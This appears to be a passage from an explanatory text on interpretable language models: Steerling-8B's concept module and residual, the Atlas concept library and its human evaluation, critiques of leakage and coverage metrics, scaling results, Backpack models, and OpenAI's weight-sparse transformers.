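The number Kᵢ·W_y is fixed after training. It is the weight of concept i for token y, just as "black wings" has a weight for crows. Suppose the candidate token is "goal":

| Part | Activation | Weight for "goal" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football matches | 0.9 | 4 | +3.6 |
| Business planning | 0.2 | 2 | +0.4 |
| Unnamed concepts, together | – | – | +1.5 |
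| Residual | – | – | +0.5 |
| Total | | | 6.0 |

In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can be active at one position, so such tables are short enough for a person to read.

Because the residual is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up exactly to the original hidden state, and the output is the same as it would be without the module. Anyone could split an ordinary model's hidden state using random directions in place of concepts, and the sum would be just as exact, with nearly everything in the residual. An exact sum therefore doesn't show that the concepts capture much of the hidden state. Steerling-8B differs from an ordinary model split this way because Guide Labs trained the activations to match labels and randomly dropped part of the residual, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so that the model could not depend on it too heavily.

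### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues define when a model counts as inherently interpretable. Their definition always refers to a particular kind of explanation, such as a list of concept contributions.

1. Nativeness: the parts that the explanation names take part in computing the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change if someone changes one of those parts.
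3. Validity: the model met changes of that kind during training.
4. Interpretation: the description that people see for each part is accurate.
5. Coverage: the parts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The definition is useful mainly because it separates the first three conditions, which concern the arithmetic, from the last two, which concern what the arithmetic means. Leakage breaks only the fourth condition. If a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender, its contribution still predicts exactly what happens when someone switches it off.

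Because the structure is additive, a concept's contribution predicts the effect of changing that concept if the change happens in the last step. When Guide Labs steers the model, it adds the concept's direction to the hidden states of earlier layers as well. The layers in between then process the changed states, so the contribution no longer predicts the whole effect.

Post-hoc methods that blank out words fail the validity condition when applied to an ordinary classifier, because its training did not include texts with gaps. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in blanks, which is an advantage when testing which words of a prompt mattered. Guide Labs uses Integrated Gradients for this, but that method benefits only partly because it also relies on blends between the blank and the actual word, which training did not include.

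### Where the 33,000 concepts come from

A person can list 112 attributes of birds, but nobody had a list of concepts for everything on the web, so Guide Labs generated one with a system called Atlas. An existing language model, Mistral Small, tagged 44 million short passages with free-form labels, producing about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. The researchers grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral name the rest and merged near-duplicates. Science accounts for 38% of the resulting concepts. Besides topics, the list has about 80 labels for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups.

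A smaller model then labelled the training text, some 11 billion passages. A label applies to a whole passage and doesn't mark the words that express the concept. Training therefore combines the activations kₜ at the masked positions t of a passage into the chance that the concept occurs at least once:

k(passage) = 1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 at three positions give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.86. One high activation is enough to make the result high, and the model has to learn which position should have it.

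Madsen and colleagues also used Mistral to grade much of this work, including its own tags. Because a language model might give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster and then approve it, they ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine annotators, who had not seen the label, tried to name what the words had in common. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of the 303 responses, a borderline one in 27% and mostly noise in 17%.

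In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the word lists on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from.

| Name | Average fit |
|---|---|
| Atlas's name | 3.98 |
| Names that other annotators had written | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Name of a neighbour in the subject classification | 2.08 |

So Atlas names word lists at least as well as people do. But the study tested the library, which existed before the model did, so it doesn't show what the trained model's activations encode, which is what the fourth condition is about. Similarly, annotators of the bird photographs could agree perfectly on what "yellow wing" means even if the network's score for it leaked.

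### Tests of the trained model's concepts

Madsen and colleagues tested the model itself automatically, using Mistral to rate how well the tokens that each concept raises most matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5 before instruction tuning (the last stage, which teaches a model to answer requests) and 3.81 after it, both slightly below the grade for "mostly" matching. The test checks how a concept affects the output but not what activates the concept, so it does not measure leakage.

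The error in predicting labels doesn't settle that either. It averaged 0.002 over all concepts, but at that precision the figure is close to uninformative, because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. If passages have about eight labels each, as in a test of the annotator, a model that gave all 33,732 concepts the same tiny probability in every passage would also have an error of about 0.002.

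Guide Labs tried to limit leakage. For much of the training, it replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones before the last step, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. In the second stage, it reduced these replacements to zero so that the model would adapt to its own predictions. It also penalised correlation between the named and unnamed parts. That penalty has the weakness that Mahinpei and colleagues found in decorrelation, and the measured overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction tuning. The obvious next test would be to compare the information in a concept's score with the information in its label, as the leakage measures for image models do, because none of the paper's four main metrics makes that comparison.

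Steering gives more direct evidence that the names describe the concepts. The researchers turned up one of 72 randomly chosen concepts at a time while the model wrote, and Mistral rated from 0 to 2 how strongly the text expressed it. The average was 0.03 without steering, 1.07 with steering after the first stage of training, and 1.25 with steering after the second, in which Guide Labs explicitly trained concepts to respond when turned up and to favour their typical words. However, steering made the text worse. After the first stage, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59.

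### The share left in the residual

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage as

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to a token's score, without its sign. The average was 0.876 before instruction tuning and 0.893 after it, which leaves 12.4% and 10.7% for the residual.

Those are respectable figures, but the calculation adds the contributions of named and unnamed concepts, and there are three times as many unnamed ones. Coverage would still be 89% if the named concepts contributed 30% and the unnamed ones 59%, so the figure doesn't mean that a person can read almost 90% of a prediction.

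Ignoring the signs also makes coverage look too high when contributions cancel. Suppose the named concepts add 5 points, the unnamed ones subtract 4.5 and the residual adds 0.6. Coverage is then 9.5 / 10.1, or 94%, although the residual supplies more than half of the final 1.1 points.

Guide Labs tried a smaller model without a residual. Coverage was 100% by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, fell from about 36% to 31%. The company kept the residual because the list of concepts doesn't contain everything the task needs, which is also why image models have bypasses.

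Most of the model still cannot be read directly. The concept module has 4% of the parameters, and the transformer that computes the activations has nearly all the others. A reader can see that "football matches" was active at 0.9 and raised "goal" by 3.6 points, but not how the 32 layers computed 0.9. In this respect Steerling-8B resembles the heart failure model, whose multipliers came from recurrent networks that nobody could read. Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee covers particular questions and not every neuron or attention head.

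### Accuracy and scale

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.24 trillion tokens, about five sixths of them from a filtered collection of web text and machine-written rephrasings of that text. Further training on 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code, repaired weaknesses of the first run. The table gives average scores on the paper's two sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
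|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call this competitive, given that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That is fair before instruction tuning, though OLMo 2 is almost 16 points ahead. After tuning, Steerling-8B is about 20 points behind the three strongest models in the table. We can't tell from these comparisons how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in their data and in how they generate text. LLaDA, which also works by filling in blanks, is the closest match in design.

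A better test is to train the same model with and without the concept module. The researchers did this with models of about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, including both models that fill in blanks and ordinary ones that write from left to right. They conclude that the module shifts the relation between computing power and error by a small, fixed amount, so making a model readable doesn't hurt its performance more as it gets larger. Performance dropped most in the smallest models, because the concept module, with its named and unnamed concepts, makes up about 89% of a model that size.

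There is less evidence at full scale. The models with concepts in this experiment covered a 30-fold range of computing power, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest of them. The researchers had no version of Steerling-8B without concepts to compare it with, but they could check their forecast. From the small models, they predicted an error of 2.61. The actual error was 2.72, somewhat worse than predicted, but their forecast was far closer than a simple straight-line one.

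They also found that all four interpretability metrics improved with computing power, which is the paper's most surprising claim. The trend is believable, but problems with the metrics limit what it shows. Coverage, for instance, can rise because the unnamed concepts contribute more to the model's output. The forecasts from computing power alone were also slightly too high for coverage (0.915, against an actual 0.876) and for how well concepts match their names (3.87, against 3.77).

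### Backpack models

Backpack models, which Hewitt and others introduced in 2023, also make the last step additive, but they use word senses where Steerling-8B uses named concepts. As Gao and colleagues describe, every word in the vocabulary has several sense vectors, which stay the same in every context. A transformer reads the text and computes a score α, never negative, for each sense of each word. The model adds up the sense vectors in proportion to these scores and predicts the next token from the sum:

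score of y = Σ α × (sense vector · W_y)

Suppose one sense of "bank" raises the score of "loan" by 4 points and another lowers it by 1. In a text about mortgages, where the two senses have scores of 0.8 and 0.1, "bank" contributes 3.2 − 0.1 = 3.1 points to "loan". In a text about rivers, the scores might be 0.1 and 0.8, and the contribution would be 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 points.

This solves the problem that made attention misleading on movie reviews, where the hidden state at "was" could contain information from the whole text. A sense vector of "was" contains only a sense of that word. Unlike the classifier that processed each word alone, the model can still use context, because the scores depend on the whole text. Since a score can't be negative, context can strengthen or weaken a sense but never reverse its effect, so the model has to pick different senses to handle "not good".

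The senses have no names, so they can't be mislabelled, but a person must guess what each one stands for from the tokens it favours. The transformer that computes the scores is as hard to read as any other. The first Backpack language model needed 170 million parameters to match the error of a GPT-2 model with 124 million. Madsen and colleagues note that models of this kind have so far been much smaller than Steerling-8B.

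### Transformers with few connections

An OpenAI team led by Leo Gao tried to make interpretable the part of the model that both of these designs leave unexplained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then connects to just a few others, so a person can follow a calculation from one part of the model to the next. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron affects so many others that a person soon loses track.

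For a simple task, the team looked for the circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit relies mainly on two early neurons. One responds to any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. A reader can check each step against the weights.

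The sparse models' circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same error. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the team had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the team fully traced circuits only for tasks about as simple as matching quotation marks.
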